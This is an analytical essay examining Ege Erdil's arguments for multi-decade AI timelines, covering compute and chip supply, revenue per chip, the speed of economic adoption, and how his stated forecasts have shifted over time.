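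The agents would have to be good enough that adding more of them is like adding researchers. If they ran out of ideas as quickly as METR's did, the results would look like a compute bottleneck even if there wasn't one. The groups would also need to work without seeing one another's discoveries, or those with little compute could benefit from experiments that other groups had run.

The laboratory should then test the best methods from each group on much larger models. If the groups with many agents and few chips found methods that still worked at full scale, Erdil's case against a software-only singularity would be much weaker. If their improvements disappeared as the models grew, he would have his first direct evidence that experiment compute is the bottleneck he expects.

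## How much compute AI workers would need

The supply of chips also limits how many AI workers can run at once. If a system could do every remote job but each copy needed a thousand chips, most people would keep their jobs until factories had made many more chips. Erdil expects the first such systems to be no better than human brains at turning computing power into economic value, and possibly worse. He doesn't expect them to work much faster than people either.

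### A shrinking speed advantage

Erdil argues that AI's advantage over people in speed and cost gets smaller with each new kind of task it learns to do. People often assume instead that once AI can do a task at all, it soon does it far faster and more cheaply than a person. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports.

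He explains the pattern with Moravec's paradox. Reasoning models and agents also generate a lot of intermediate text before each answer or action, which takes time and computing power. If the pattern continues, AI will do the last remote jobs it learns at about human speed or slower.

Three tasks are weak evidence of a trend, but later evidence on computer use fits it. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts an AI worker's output of code and documents at 10 to 100 times a person's, but gives it no speed advantage at operating ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 72.7% of the time and people 72.4%, but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people. Some of this slowness may come from making AI use menus designed for people.

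A model's design also matters. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a finding that delays on long inputs grow with the square of the input's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 but almost in proportion to it for Claude 5, so doubling the input would quadruple the delay for GPT-5.6 and only about double it for Claude 5.

Erdil's claim is about what AI costs when it can first do a job, and that cost can fall quickly afterwards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If an AI accountant cost as much as a human one at first, a similar fall would cut its cost to a tenth of that within two years.

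### Matching the world's brains

Erdil reasons that AI will initially need at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people who now do remote work. He then sets the threshold at the combined computing power of all human brains. Eight billion brains at 1e15 FLOP per second each come to 8e24 FLOP per second, or roughly 1e25.

On the supply side, Erdil expects that in 20 years a dollar will buy about 3e20 FLOP if chips keep improving at their present rate. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3e33 FLOP a year, or about 1e26 per second, which is ten times as much as all the brains. He treats that date as a reasonable default for when AI work will overtake human work in economic importance, because spending may not reach that level and AI may use its compute less efficiently than a brain does.

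He doesn't state the rate of improvement, but 30% a year fits. Working backwards at that rate from 3e20 FLOP per dollar gives 1.6e18 in 2025, which is what an H100 delivers when rented for about $2.30 an hour. At that price, $10 trillion a year would have bought 5e23 FLOP per second, a sixteenth of what all the brains can do. If chips improve by 30% a year, this gap closes in a little over ten years.

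The table shows when $10 trillion a year would buy enough compute, starting from the 2025 price. It uses annual improvement rates of 30% and 49%, the second of which Epoch AI measured for chips sold since 2023. The figure of 700 million remote workers, a fifth of a global workforce of 3.5 billion, is an assumption.

| FLOP per second per brain | Everyone alive, 30% a year | Everyone alive, 49% a year | Remote workers, 30% a year | Remote workers, 49% a year |
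| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e14 | 2027 | 2026 | by 2025 | by 2025 |
| 1e15 | 2036 | 2032 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 1e16 | 2044 | 2038 | 2035 | 2032 |

If chips improve by 30% a year, Erdil's own estimate for the brain gives a date of 2036. He gets 20 years by allowing a spare factor of ten. A tenfold change in the brain estimate, the number of people or the budget moves the date by about nine years if chips improve by 30% a year, and by about six years if they improve by 49%. The hundredfold uncertainty about the brain therefore makes the date uncertain by 12 to 18 years.

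The early dates are unrealistic because they assume spending of $10 trillion a year on AI compute, and nobody spends that much. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If spending stayed at that level, the central date would be later, at about 2045.

The 49% rate is also a poor basis for a long extrapolation. It comes from only three years of data, in which performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

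### Who has to be matched

Matching every brain on Earth is a much stricter condition than Erdil's reasoning requires. The total includes children, pensioners, farmers and everyone who is asleep. Chips can also run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. If there are 700 million remote workers, only about 170 million are working at an average moment, or roughly one in 48 of the world's population. Matching only those brains instead of all eight billion brings the date forward by about 15 years at 30% annual growth.

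Chips don't reach their advertised speed in practice, which offsets some of this. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that running models uses 5 to 30% of a chip's peak performance. At 20%, matching 170 million working brains would take about 830 million H100 equivalents, still about a tenth of the eight billion that Erdil's threshold implies.

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that data centres were running 12 to 16 million of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend continues, the total sold will reach about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026 and 120 million by the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had projected 100 million by the end of 2027, so the rival view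 relied on a plausible number of chips.

At the same growth rate, the stock would reach 830 million in early 2030 and eight billion in 2032. But *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on Patel's website, gives a good reason to expect slower growth. It attributes a threefold annual increase in compute to three factors:

- 1.4-fold from better chips
- 1.2-fold from new factories
- 1.8-fold from taking factory capacity away from other devices

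By the end of 2027, factories will have little capacity left to switch, so growth would be about 1.7-fold a year. The stock would then reach 830 million around 2031 and eight billion around 2036. AI companies also need chips for research and training. If only half the chips were available to run AI workers, each date would be a little over a year later.

Counting FLOP may not be the best way to measure the supply, because agents also need fast memory. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that, based on memory supply, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. The top of that range is about the number of remote workers on the job at any moment, although an agent may do more or less than a person.

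Epoch AI has also estimated the number of AI workers without using the brain as a reference. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was generating roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and eight million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of seven million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

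Dividing OpenAI's compute by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 AI workers. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate of seven million, but the difference is actually 70-fold. That would still greatly change Erdil's calculation if it applied to every remote job. However, it applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and his argument is that the remaining tasks will need more compute.

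### Revenue per chip

Erdil's second argument is based on AI revenue per chip. In April 2025 he estimated the world's supply of data-centre compute at the low millions of H100 equivalents and AI revenue at the low tens of billions of dollars a year. That gave about $10,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, close to world output per person. He said revenue per H100 equivalent hadn't grown since the release of ChatGPT, although the models had become much more capable. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if it fell by 2030.

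The $10,000 figure looks too high. Epoch AI's later estimates imply about 6.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2025, and earning $10,000 on each would have required $67 billion in revenue. The trend matters more for Erdil's argument. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as an annual rate. The table divides that revenue by the world's stock of AI chips, using Epoch AI's growth figures to fill in the years without a published total.

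| Date | Revenue of the two companies | World stock, H100 equivalents | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 1.7 million | $1,200 |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 6.7 million | $1,000 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 20 million | $1,500 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | about 34 million | $3,100 |

Erdil was right that revenue per chip wasn't growing when he wrote, but it has since tripled. The table's revenue per chip is lower than his because it counts everyone's chips but only the two companies' share of the industry's revenue. The estimate of $175 billion that You and Bye cite for all generative AI revenue in June 2026 works out at roughly $7,000 to $9,000 for each H100 equivalent in operation.

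Dividing each company's revenue by the number of chips it uses shows where the increase came from. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Over that year, its revenue per H100 equivalent fell from about $14,000 to $12,000. Anthropic used 1.19 million at the end of 2025, and its revenue was about $7,600 per H100 equivalent. If both companies were quadrupling their compute every year, as Epoch AI expected for 2026, revenue per H100 equivalent had fallen to about $10,000 at OpenAI by August and risen to about $24,000 at Anthropic by the end of July.

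So almost all of the increase came from Anthropic. Different accounting methods exaggerate the gap, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share. That difference can't explain why Anthropic's figure tripled in seven months, unless cloud platform sales became a much larger share of its business.

A bigger problem with Erdil's argument is that revenue per chip doesn't measure how productive AI is. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. If each one could earn $250,000 a year, companies would buy more until competition drove earnings down towards the cost of owning and running a chip. We should therefore expect flat revenue per chip whenever manufacturers can keep up with demand, even if AI is becoming much more useful. Earnings should rise mainly when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026.

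### What chips cost to rent

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected the price to fall as newer chips arrived. Some customers renewed at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to demand for coding agents, open models and AI-generated video, and to sharply rising memory prices that led some operators to delay new data centres.

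Prices vary widely with the chip and the contract:

| What the customer rents | Price per chip per hour |
| --- | --- |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 |
| H100 from Amazon, on demand, 2026 | $6.88 |
| Chips from 2020–2023, median posted price, November 2026 | $1.60 |
| Chips from 2024 or later, median posted price, November 2026 | $5.45 |

The Amazon price comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices*, which found in October that list prices had risen at several providers. The medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, whose sample changes from month to month. Large customers may pay even more for secure, reliable clusters. The essay on Patel's website says Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, or about $11 an hour per chip.

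The same essay predicts that compute will become far more expensive. An AI that matched a human software engineer and ran on one H100 equivalent would do work worth over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the chip's current rent. Erdil, by contrast, saw no reason for earnings per chip to rise dramatically before AI had automated the economy. So far, rents have risen as the essay predicts, but a 40% increase is far short of a 15-fold one. Either current AI can't do an engineer's whole job, or it needs many more than one chip to do it.

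Higher rents also reduce what a budget can buy. If rents rose 15-fold, $10 trillion would buy enough compute about ten years later than it otherwise would, assuming 30% annual improvement. But scarcity raises the price of chips without making them harder to manufacture, and much of the extra money would go to companies with a strong reason to build more.

### What a finished task costs

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do a software task for $1 to $10 that would take a human engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. Failures and checking narrow this advantage. If the AI succeeds half the time, each success costs $2 to $20 in model use. If an engineer spends ten minutes checking each attempt, that adds $17 to $33 per success. The AI is then only 1.4 to 2.8 times cheaper, and human time is usually most of the cost.

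Research agents use more compute. The Claude agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment cost about $22.50 an hour. If 40 to 80% of that was Anthropic's margin, the rest would be enough to rent two to six H100s, although some of it may have been spent on experiments. This fits Erdil's prediction that agents will initially need at least as much compute as a human brain for hard, open-ended work.

The median OpenAI researcher uses over $600 worth of AI a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI reported in October that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. The $150,000 figure isn't the price of replacing a person, because OpenAI's own costs are lower and one researcher can direct several agents.

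AI can still be profitable at these levels of compute. At $2.35 an hour each, 20 H100s rent for $47 an hour. An AI that needed that many to keep up with one engineer would therefore cost slightly less than an engineer at $50 an hour, even on Erdil's assumption that an H100 is about as powerful as a brain. For well-paid work, the number of chips in the world is likely to limit the use of AI more than their price does.

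### Copying models and choosing their jobs

Erdil grants that AI workers have two important advantages over people. Copies of a trained model don't each have to learn the job. Companies can also assign AI to the most valuable work first, so it should initially replace unusually productive people instead of average ones. He expects both advantages to eventually make AI more productive per FLOP, perhaps after it has automated most of the economy. But he points out that they already existed in 2025 without making revenue per chip especially high.

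The essay on Patel's website cites Anthropic's results as evidence of the benefits of copying, because revenue has grown about tenfold a year on roughly three times as much compute. Higher prices partly explain why revenue has grown faster than compute. The essay puts Anthropic's gross margin at 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% for running its Fable model in 2026. AI labs have also moved chips from research to serving customers, which raises revenue without making any chip more productive.

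In *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, Tunguz (2026) quotes an estimate that a megawatt of compute costs $10 to $15 million and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Competition would probably narrow that gap.

AI could account for a much larger share of wages than of jobs if it took highly paid jobs first. Suppose the 50 million H100 equivalents expected by the end of 2026 all ran AI workers at 20% of peak performance, with each worker needing as much compute as a brain. Running around the clock, they could do the work of about 42 million full-time employees, or 6% of 700 million remote workers. If the jobs they took paid an average of $100,000, however, those jobs would account for $4.2 trillion in wages, about a fifth of Erdil's $20 trillion total.

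AI could therefore have a very large economic effect long before there was enough compute to replace every remote worker. This is a weaker reason to expect Erdil's own milestone sooner, because full automation also includes the hundreds of millions of remote jobs that pay much less.

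## How fast the economy can take up AI

Even if there are enough chips, an AI system affects the economy only when people use it. Erdil and Barnett wrote in an Epoch AI essay that AI could speed up chip production, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that serve that chain. A laboratory that kept its best system to itself would still have to wait for chips from factories staffed by people.

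Wide use also helps fund more equipment and produces data. Erdil told Patel that ChatGPT sometimes has users choose the better of two answers because their choices help OpenAI train its models. He added that people had spent about 30 years filling the internet with the text that models learn from. A developer with only 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the tens of trillions Besiroglu mentioned, would struggle to train a leading model.

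Slow deployment would therefore delay the acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu expect. They don't expect deployment to be slow, because they think people overstate the regulatory and social barriers. Erdil's forecasts also suggest that he expects most of the wait to come before AI has the necessary abilities. On the podcast he recorded with Barnett the month before publishing his 20-year figure, his median was still 30 years for full automation of remote work, and about 35 for economic growth above 5% a year. The five-year gap isn't a forecast of how long adoption takes, since growth could pass 5% before AI can do every remote job.

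### The case for quick adoption

Erdil thought people get their sense of the barriers to AI from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight. He said all three would be more useful with less regulation, but none is nearly as valuable as automating labour. Besiroglu added that ordinary people would benefit, because wages could stay high for a while, even for workers who had to change jobs, and many Americans own homes or retirement accounts that would rise enormously in value. He thought AI could have very deep support even while it completely changed the labour market. Erdil was more cautious and found the politics hard to forecast, but he thought it far from obvious that job losses would make AI unpopular.

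He expects countries to respond differently, with the more permissive ones growing faster and others eventually copying them, as happened in the Industrial Revolution. He also thinks the United States could achieve explosive growth even if the rest of the world refused to adopt AI. If so, the date depends on the most permissive large economy rather than the average one.

Governments usually decide whether to allow automation task by task. For example, they decide whether AI may prescribe drugs or represent someone in court. Each decision brings only a small part of the total gain from automating labour, and the doctors and lawyers who would lose from it are well organised. The size of the total gain is therefore a weaker reason to expect governments to allow automation than it looks. Housing is a discouraging precedent, since the people who would benefit from new homes often lose to a smaller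 number of neighbours who don't want them.

Erdil conceded to Patel that regulation seemed the strongest objection to explosive growth, since the world has avoided some technologies, such as human cloning. AI is more valuable than cloning and matters more for national security, so he thinks a similar ban is less likely. But he wouldn't call it unreasonable to put the chance of effective global coordination at 10 to 20%. Such coordination might let companies use AI but slow them enough to prevent explosive growth.

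Patel also asked whether companies would need time to find out what AI is good for. Besiroglu answered that ChatGPT had spread extremely fast, and Patel replied that it was a purely digital service. Erdil's better answer was that companies already know how to take on new workers. Even in a particularly difficult job, a new employee may need only about six months to become productive, and an AI that could do the whole job would fit into the same routine. Today's companies have to rearrange their work around tools that do only part of a job, so on this account adoption is slow largely because AI still lacks abilities.

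### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adoption itself will be the main brake. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant. Their point is that a better model has little effect until someone builds a useful product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, matches each stage with a way to measure it:

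| Stage | Example | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether the product helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Proponents' main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric machinery had little visible effect on productivity. The large gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

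This history is awkward for Erdil, because factory owners who added electric power without changing much else also gained less than they had hoped. But the precedent fits AI that assists employees much better than AI that replaces them. A new source of power mostly saves on power, whereas an AI that does a person's whole job saves that person's wage, so a company could gain a great deal from it without redesigning anything.

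AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used modern ones such as transformers. Safety is one reason. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

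The 50 cases may overstate the lag, though. A more complex model might not predict crime much better from the same few facts about a person, and if it doesn't, not using one isn't a delay in adopting something useful.

Outside these areas, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or company, and companies may refuse to share their data. They contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through practice, but this took over two decades because developers could expand the practice only as fast as safety allowed.

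In his slides, Narayanan writes that AI can't learn much more from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Erdil expects broad deployment for a similar reason. He thinks wide use will produce better AI, which more companies will then use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this loop to take decades. If they are right about its speed, and Erdil is right that AI needs data from this use, he should also expect AI's abilities to arrive later.

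In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. One difference is that AI may be able to do some of the work of introducing AI, such as connecting it to a company's software or writing down how experienced employees do their jobs, whereas electricity couldn't redesign a factory.

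### Usage in 2024

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, about two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But computers were expensive, and most people used AI so rarely that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875%.

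At both ends of the range, the gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate implies that AI made each hour of work done with it 25% more productive. If every American had used these tools in every working hour, productivity would have risen by a one-time 25%, or a little over 2% a year if spread over ten years. Slow adoption kept the gain below 1%, but even instant and universal adoption of the same tools would have fallen far short of explosive growth.

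The figures are more than two years old and come from a time when few people had a reliable AI agent. The share of hours and the gain per hour have presumably both risen since then, but the same calculation would work with newer numbers. The share of hours mostly measures adoption, and the gain per hour mostly measures ability, although people also use AI more when it is better.

### Two different reasons for a late date

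Erdil's 20-year median is for when AI will gain an ability. It depends on how much AI still has to learn and how fast computing power can grow, and it doesn't assume that companies will be slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast AI's effects on the economy, and their forecast would hardly change if a laboratory built a perfect AI remote worker tomorrow.

A surprisingly capable new model is evidence against Erdil's date but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's. If today's models spread through hospitals, courts and insurance companies within a couple of years, that would be strong evidence against their view. It would be weaker evidence against Erdil's, though the extra revenue and data would give him a reason to shorten his timeline too.

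Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that automation has a clear endpoint. When AI takes over a task, the price of that task falls and people move to other work, including work that doesn't exist yet. AI might eventually do every job that existed in 2025 while most people still earn a living.

The speed of diffusion strongly affects economic growth. Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to do nearly all work would eventually make output ten times as large. Spread evenly over 40 years, that increase means growth of about 6% a year, and over 20 years about 12%. Growth reaches 30% only if the whole change takes less than nine years. Diffusion over several decades could therefore still bring growth above 5%, Erdil's lower milestone, but it would probably rule out explosive growth. Erdil's broader economic singularity requires quick adoption as well as capable AI.

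A laboratory can automate its own research without persuading a hospital to adopt AI or waiting for a new law. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI diffuses slowly, the broad-automation route slows down much more than the research-first route. Their essay gives sceptics of short timelines a reason to expect late effects, but it also weakens Erdil and Barnett's prediction that AI will automate ordinary jobs before research. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the results of automated research still have to pass through the same slow stages before they change much outside the laboratory.

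### A "Shenzhen" in the desert

Patel's desert "Shenzhen" of robot factories, named after the Chinese manufacturing city, would be a way around slow adoption. He imagined it building its own biology and chemistry laboratories and growing by 10,000% a year.

Erdil granted that such a loop could be far smaller than the world economy, but thought it probably couldn't be as small as one city. A sealed zone would have to reproduce the whole chip supply chain before it could expand. He claimed that the United States could manage alone, which sets an upper limit, although he said that a country without outside suppliers would start from a lower base and have some catching up to do. The smallest workable AI economy is therefore somewhere between a city and the United States in size.

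Its growth rate may matter more than its starting size. If the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, a zone becomes as large as everything else combined after the following times:

| Growth of the zone | Starting at 1% of world output | Starting at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% a year | 20 years | 30 years |
| 100% a year | 7 years | 10 years |
| 10,000% a year | 1 year | 1.5 years |

A zone like this would be hard to see in world statistics at first. If it started at 1% of world output and doubled every year, world growth would rise from 3% to only 4% in the first year and pass 5% in the third.

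Whether anyone would build a separate AI economy is another question. Besiroglu thought AI would do much better by using existing suppliers and markets than by setting up on an island. Erdil traced the idea to the belief in a software-only singularity, which he doesn't share. Patel replied that an AI economy could buy from existing suppliers and still outgrow everything around it. The Spanish in the Americas and the East India Company both relied heavily on local workers and still ended up in control.

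A zone that trades with the outside world is much more plausible than a sealed one, and it is close to what Erdil expects. He thinks the fastest growth may begin in a small part of the world whose borders are set mainly by regulation.

He also suspects that people imagine narrow scenarios because they expect strong barriers to broad deployment. But if he is wrong to doubt those barriers, the zone becomes more attractive. If professional bodies and courts kept AI out of most jobs, a government with spare land and cheap power could exempt developers from many of the rules, and the developers might accept the lower efficiency. Slow adoption elsewhere would then do less to prevent rapid growth than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

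The zone would still face some delays. Its builders would need the tacit knowledge of people who run chip factories now, and robots that can do almost all the physical work. Erdil's main milestone, the full automation of remote work, doesn't include those robots, so the zone would probably come too late to bring that milestone forward.

### Habits, rules or missing abilities

A company might not use AI for a job because its managers haven't changed how they work, because the law requires a person, or because AI can't do the job well enough. All three show up as low adoption in statistics, but only the last supports Erdil's long timeline for AI's abilities.

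In programming, AI adoption seems to have been slow mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Wiblin describes how the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Many other programmers changed their minds at the same time. The models had improved in those two months, but programmers' habits and the law can't have changed much.

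AI tools are unusually easy to adopt in programming, because a programmer can often start using a new tool without anyone's permission and can undo most mistakes. Anthropic's survey found that social scientists have been slower to adopt coding agents. They could use the same models as programmers, so unfamiliarity may explain much of the difference, though agents may also be less useful for their work.

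Cost doesn't explain much of the delay, at least for software. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis in which the cost of using AI to complete METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks got longer. That figure leaves out the time people spend checking the results.

Radiology may be the diffusion view's best example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and that nobody seems to have identified an ability AI lacks that explains why. Hospitals may be keeping radiologists because of legal liability. But Erdil would expect some missing abilities to go unnoticed until AI was good at everything else, so there may still be one that nobody has identified.

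The AI-run café in Stockholm is closer to a test of AI's ability alone, because Andon Labs wanted AI to run the business and no reluctant manager stood in the way. The AI still made basic mistakes. Wiblin said he would change his views substantially if such businesses became profitable and competed successfully with human managers, because AI would then be close to doing whole jobs.

Better data could separate the explanations more generally:

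| What to measure | If habits or rules are the brake | If missing abilities are the brake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI after a much better model comes out | Rises gradually | Jumps within months |
| Staff needed by new companies and old ones | New companies need far fewer people for the same output | Both need similar numbers |
| The same job in countries with different laws | AI does much more of it where the law allows | AI does little of it anywhere |
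| Companies that don't use AI for a task | Most have never tried | Most have tried and gone back to people |

New companies are particularly informative because they have no old habits to change. Patel thinks AI companies will also be able to copy successful workers and whole teams, along with everything they have learned. If he is right, the economy could take up AI without existing companies adapting, since new ones could replace them. But a company can copy a worker's tacit knowledge only if the AI can acquire that knowledge, and current models are poor at learning on the job. Some apparently organisational barriers may therefore be due to an ability that AI lacks.

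Surveys that record only whether a company uses AI are much less useful than measures of the share of work hours that involve AI, because they count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm where AI agents handle the accounts. Finished output is a better measure still.

Software shows why output matters, since the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge has grown much more than their estimated productivity. Some of the extra code may have little value, and some of the gain may be lost to the time people spend deciding what to build and reviewing what AI agents have written.

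Code may be delayed at the review stage either because the company keeps an unnecessary rule that a person must approve every change, or because the code contains mistakes that only a person would catch. The company could find out which by letting AI alone approve a random sample of low-risk changes and comparing how many faults reach customers with and without human review.

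## The probabilities the authors state, and how they have changed

Erdil has given three medians for the automation of remote work, each earlier than the last. He gave the first in *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 online dialogue in which he debated Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He gave the second on his March 2025 podcast with Barnett, and the third in April 2025, first to Patel and then in his essay on multi-decade timelines. The table lists these medians with the three founders' other forecasts for the main milestones. Calendar years are counted from the date of each statement.

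| Who and when | Exact milestone | Forecast | Calendar year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, November 2023 | AI could automate 99% of the jobs that are already fully remote | 40 years | 2063 |
| Erdil, March 2025 | AI could do any job that people could in principle do remotely | 30 years | 2055 |
| Erdil, March 2025 | Growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row | about 35 years | 2060 |
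| Barnett, March 2025 | The same growth | 10 to 15 years | 2035–2040 |
| Barnett, March 2025 | AI capable enough for 30% annual growth | 10 to 15 years, possibly less | 2035–2040 |
| Barnett, March 2025 | 30% annual growth itself | 20 years or slightly more | 2045 or later |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do "literally everything" that people can do remotely | about 20 years | 2045 |
| Besiroglu, April 2025 | The same | five years or 20% sooner than Erdil | 2040 or 2041 |
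| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 30% chance within ten years | by 2035 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Algorithmic progress ten times faster for at least a few months, while compute no more than doubles | about 10% within ten years | by 2035 |

The 2023 milestone is slightly easier than the later ones because it excludes the hardest 1% of jobs and any job that nobody was doing remotely at the time. So Erdil's forecast has shifted slightly more than the difference between the stated years.

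Barnett estimates 10 to 15 years until growth exceeds 5%, about a third of Erdil's figure. He said on the podcast that his view was about as far from Erdil's as from Amodei's.

Neither the title of Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, nor the heading over its opening matches Erdil's answer of 2045. Patel also asked about "another 30" years less than a minute after hearing that date, and neither guest corrected him. The number may have come from the podcast with Barnett a month earlier, when Erdil's answer was thirty years.

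### How the 30% and the 20 years fit together

Erdil's two main numbers are almost the same forecast expressed in two ways. If full automation has the same chance of arriving every year, given that it hasn't arrived already, then a 30% chance over ten years means a yearly chance of 3.5%, because the chance of ten years passing without it is 0.965^10, or 70%. At that rate, the cumulative chance passes 50% after 19.4 years.

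The same calculation gives the ten-year chance that goes with each of the other medians:

| Median | Chance in any one year | Chance within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 years (Erdil, 2023) | 1.7% | 16% |
| 30 years (Erdil, March 2025) | 2.3% | 21% |
| 20 years (Erdil, April 2025) | 3.4% | 29% |
| 16 years (Besiroglu, April 2025) | 4.2% | 35% |

Moving the median from 30 years to 20 adds only about one percentage point to the chance that transformative AI arrives in any given year. Small differences in someone's expectations for the next decade can therefore move a distant median by many years. Forecasts like these are easier to compare by their ten-year probabilities.

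A constant yearly chance is a simplification, since Erdil presumably thought full automation less likely in 2026 than in 2034. It is also hard to infer the far end of his forecast from the two numbers. A constant chance implies a 24% probability that full automation takes more than 40 years. If he thinks his estimate is equally likely to be too short or too long by a factor of two or more, that probability is 30%, the same as for ten years or less.

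### What the 30% rests on

The main reason Erdil gives for taking ten years seriously is that AI revenue would reach his threshold within that time if it kept growing at its recent rate. The 30% is therefore mostly a judgement about whether revenue will keep growing fast enough. He wrote that he would be surprised if revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, but ten years allows for some slowing. Nvidia's revenue needed seven doublings from its early 2025 level, and seven doublings in ten years means average growth of about 62% a year.

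Some of the 30% presumably comes from the chance of a software-only singularity, although Erdil doesn't break the number down. He thinks a singularity is about as likely as not if his arguments against it fail, so his overall figure of 10% implies roughly a 20% chance that the arguments are wrong (0.1 divided by 0.5), or somewhat more if a singularity could also come after the ten years are up.

If a software-only singularity would always lead to full automation of remote work before 2035, it accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points. The other 20 points must come from the 90% of cases without a singularity, so the chance of full automation before 2035 in those cases is about 22%.

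Besiroglu doubts that a software-only singularity will happen, but he thinks it is more likely if AGI arrives very soon. When Patel asked how likely it was that one would have happened if AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu answered "quite high", because compute couldn't have grown very much by then and most of the progress would have to come from software.

### Two predictions that were too slow

On the podcast, Erdil named two predictions from the 2023 dialogue that had turned out too pessimistic. AI seemed to be reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in about half the time he had expected. He had also guessed that the leading laboratories might have annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion after ten years, but by March 2025 he expected this in 2028 or 2029.

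He cared much more about the second mistake, underestimating revenue growth, because revenue measures what people will pay for. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of wages, and he thinks mathematics is only one input to a scientific process with perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks. Revenue growth had slowed less than he expected as the laboratories got bigger. OpenAI was on course to earn about $12 billion in 2025, three times its 2024 revenue, and its forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer seemed implausible to him.

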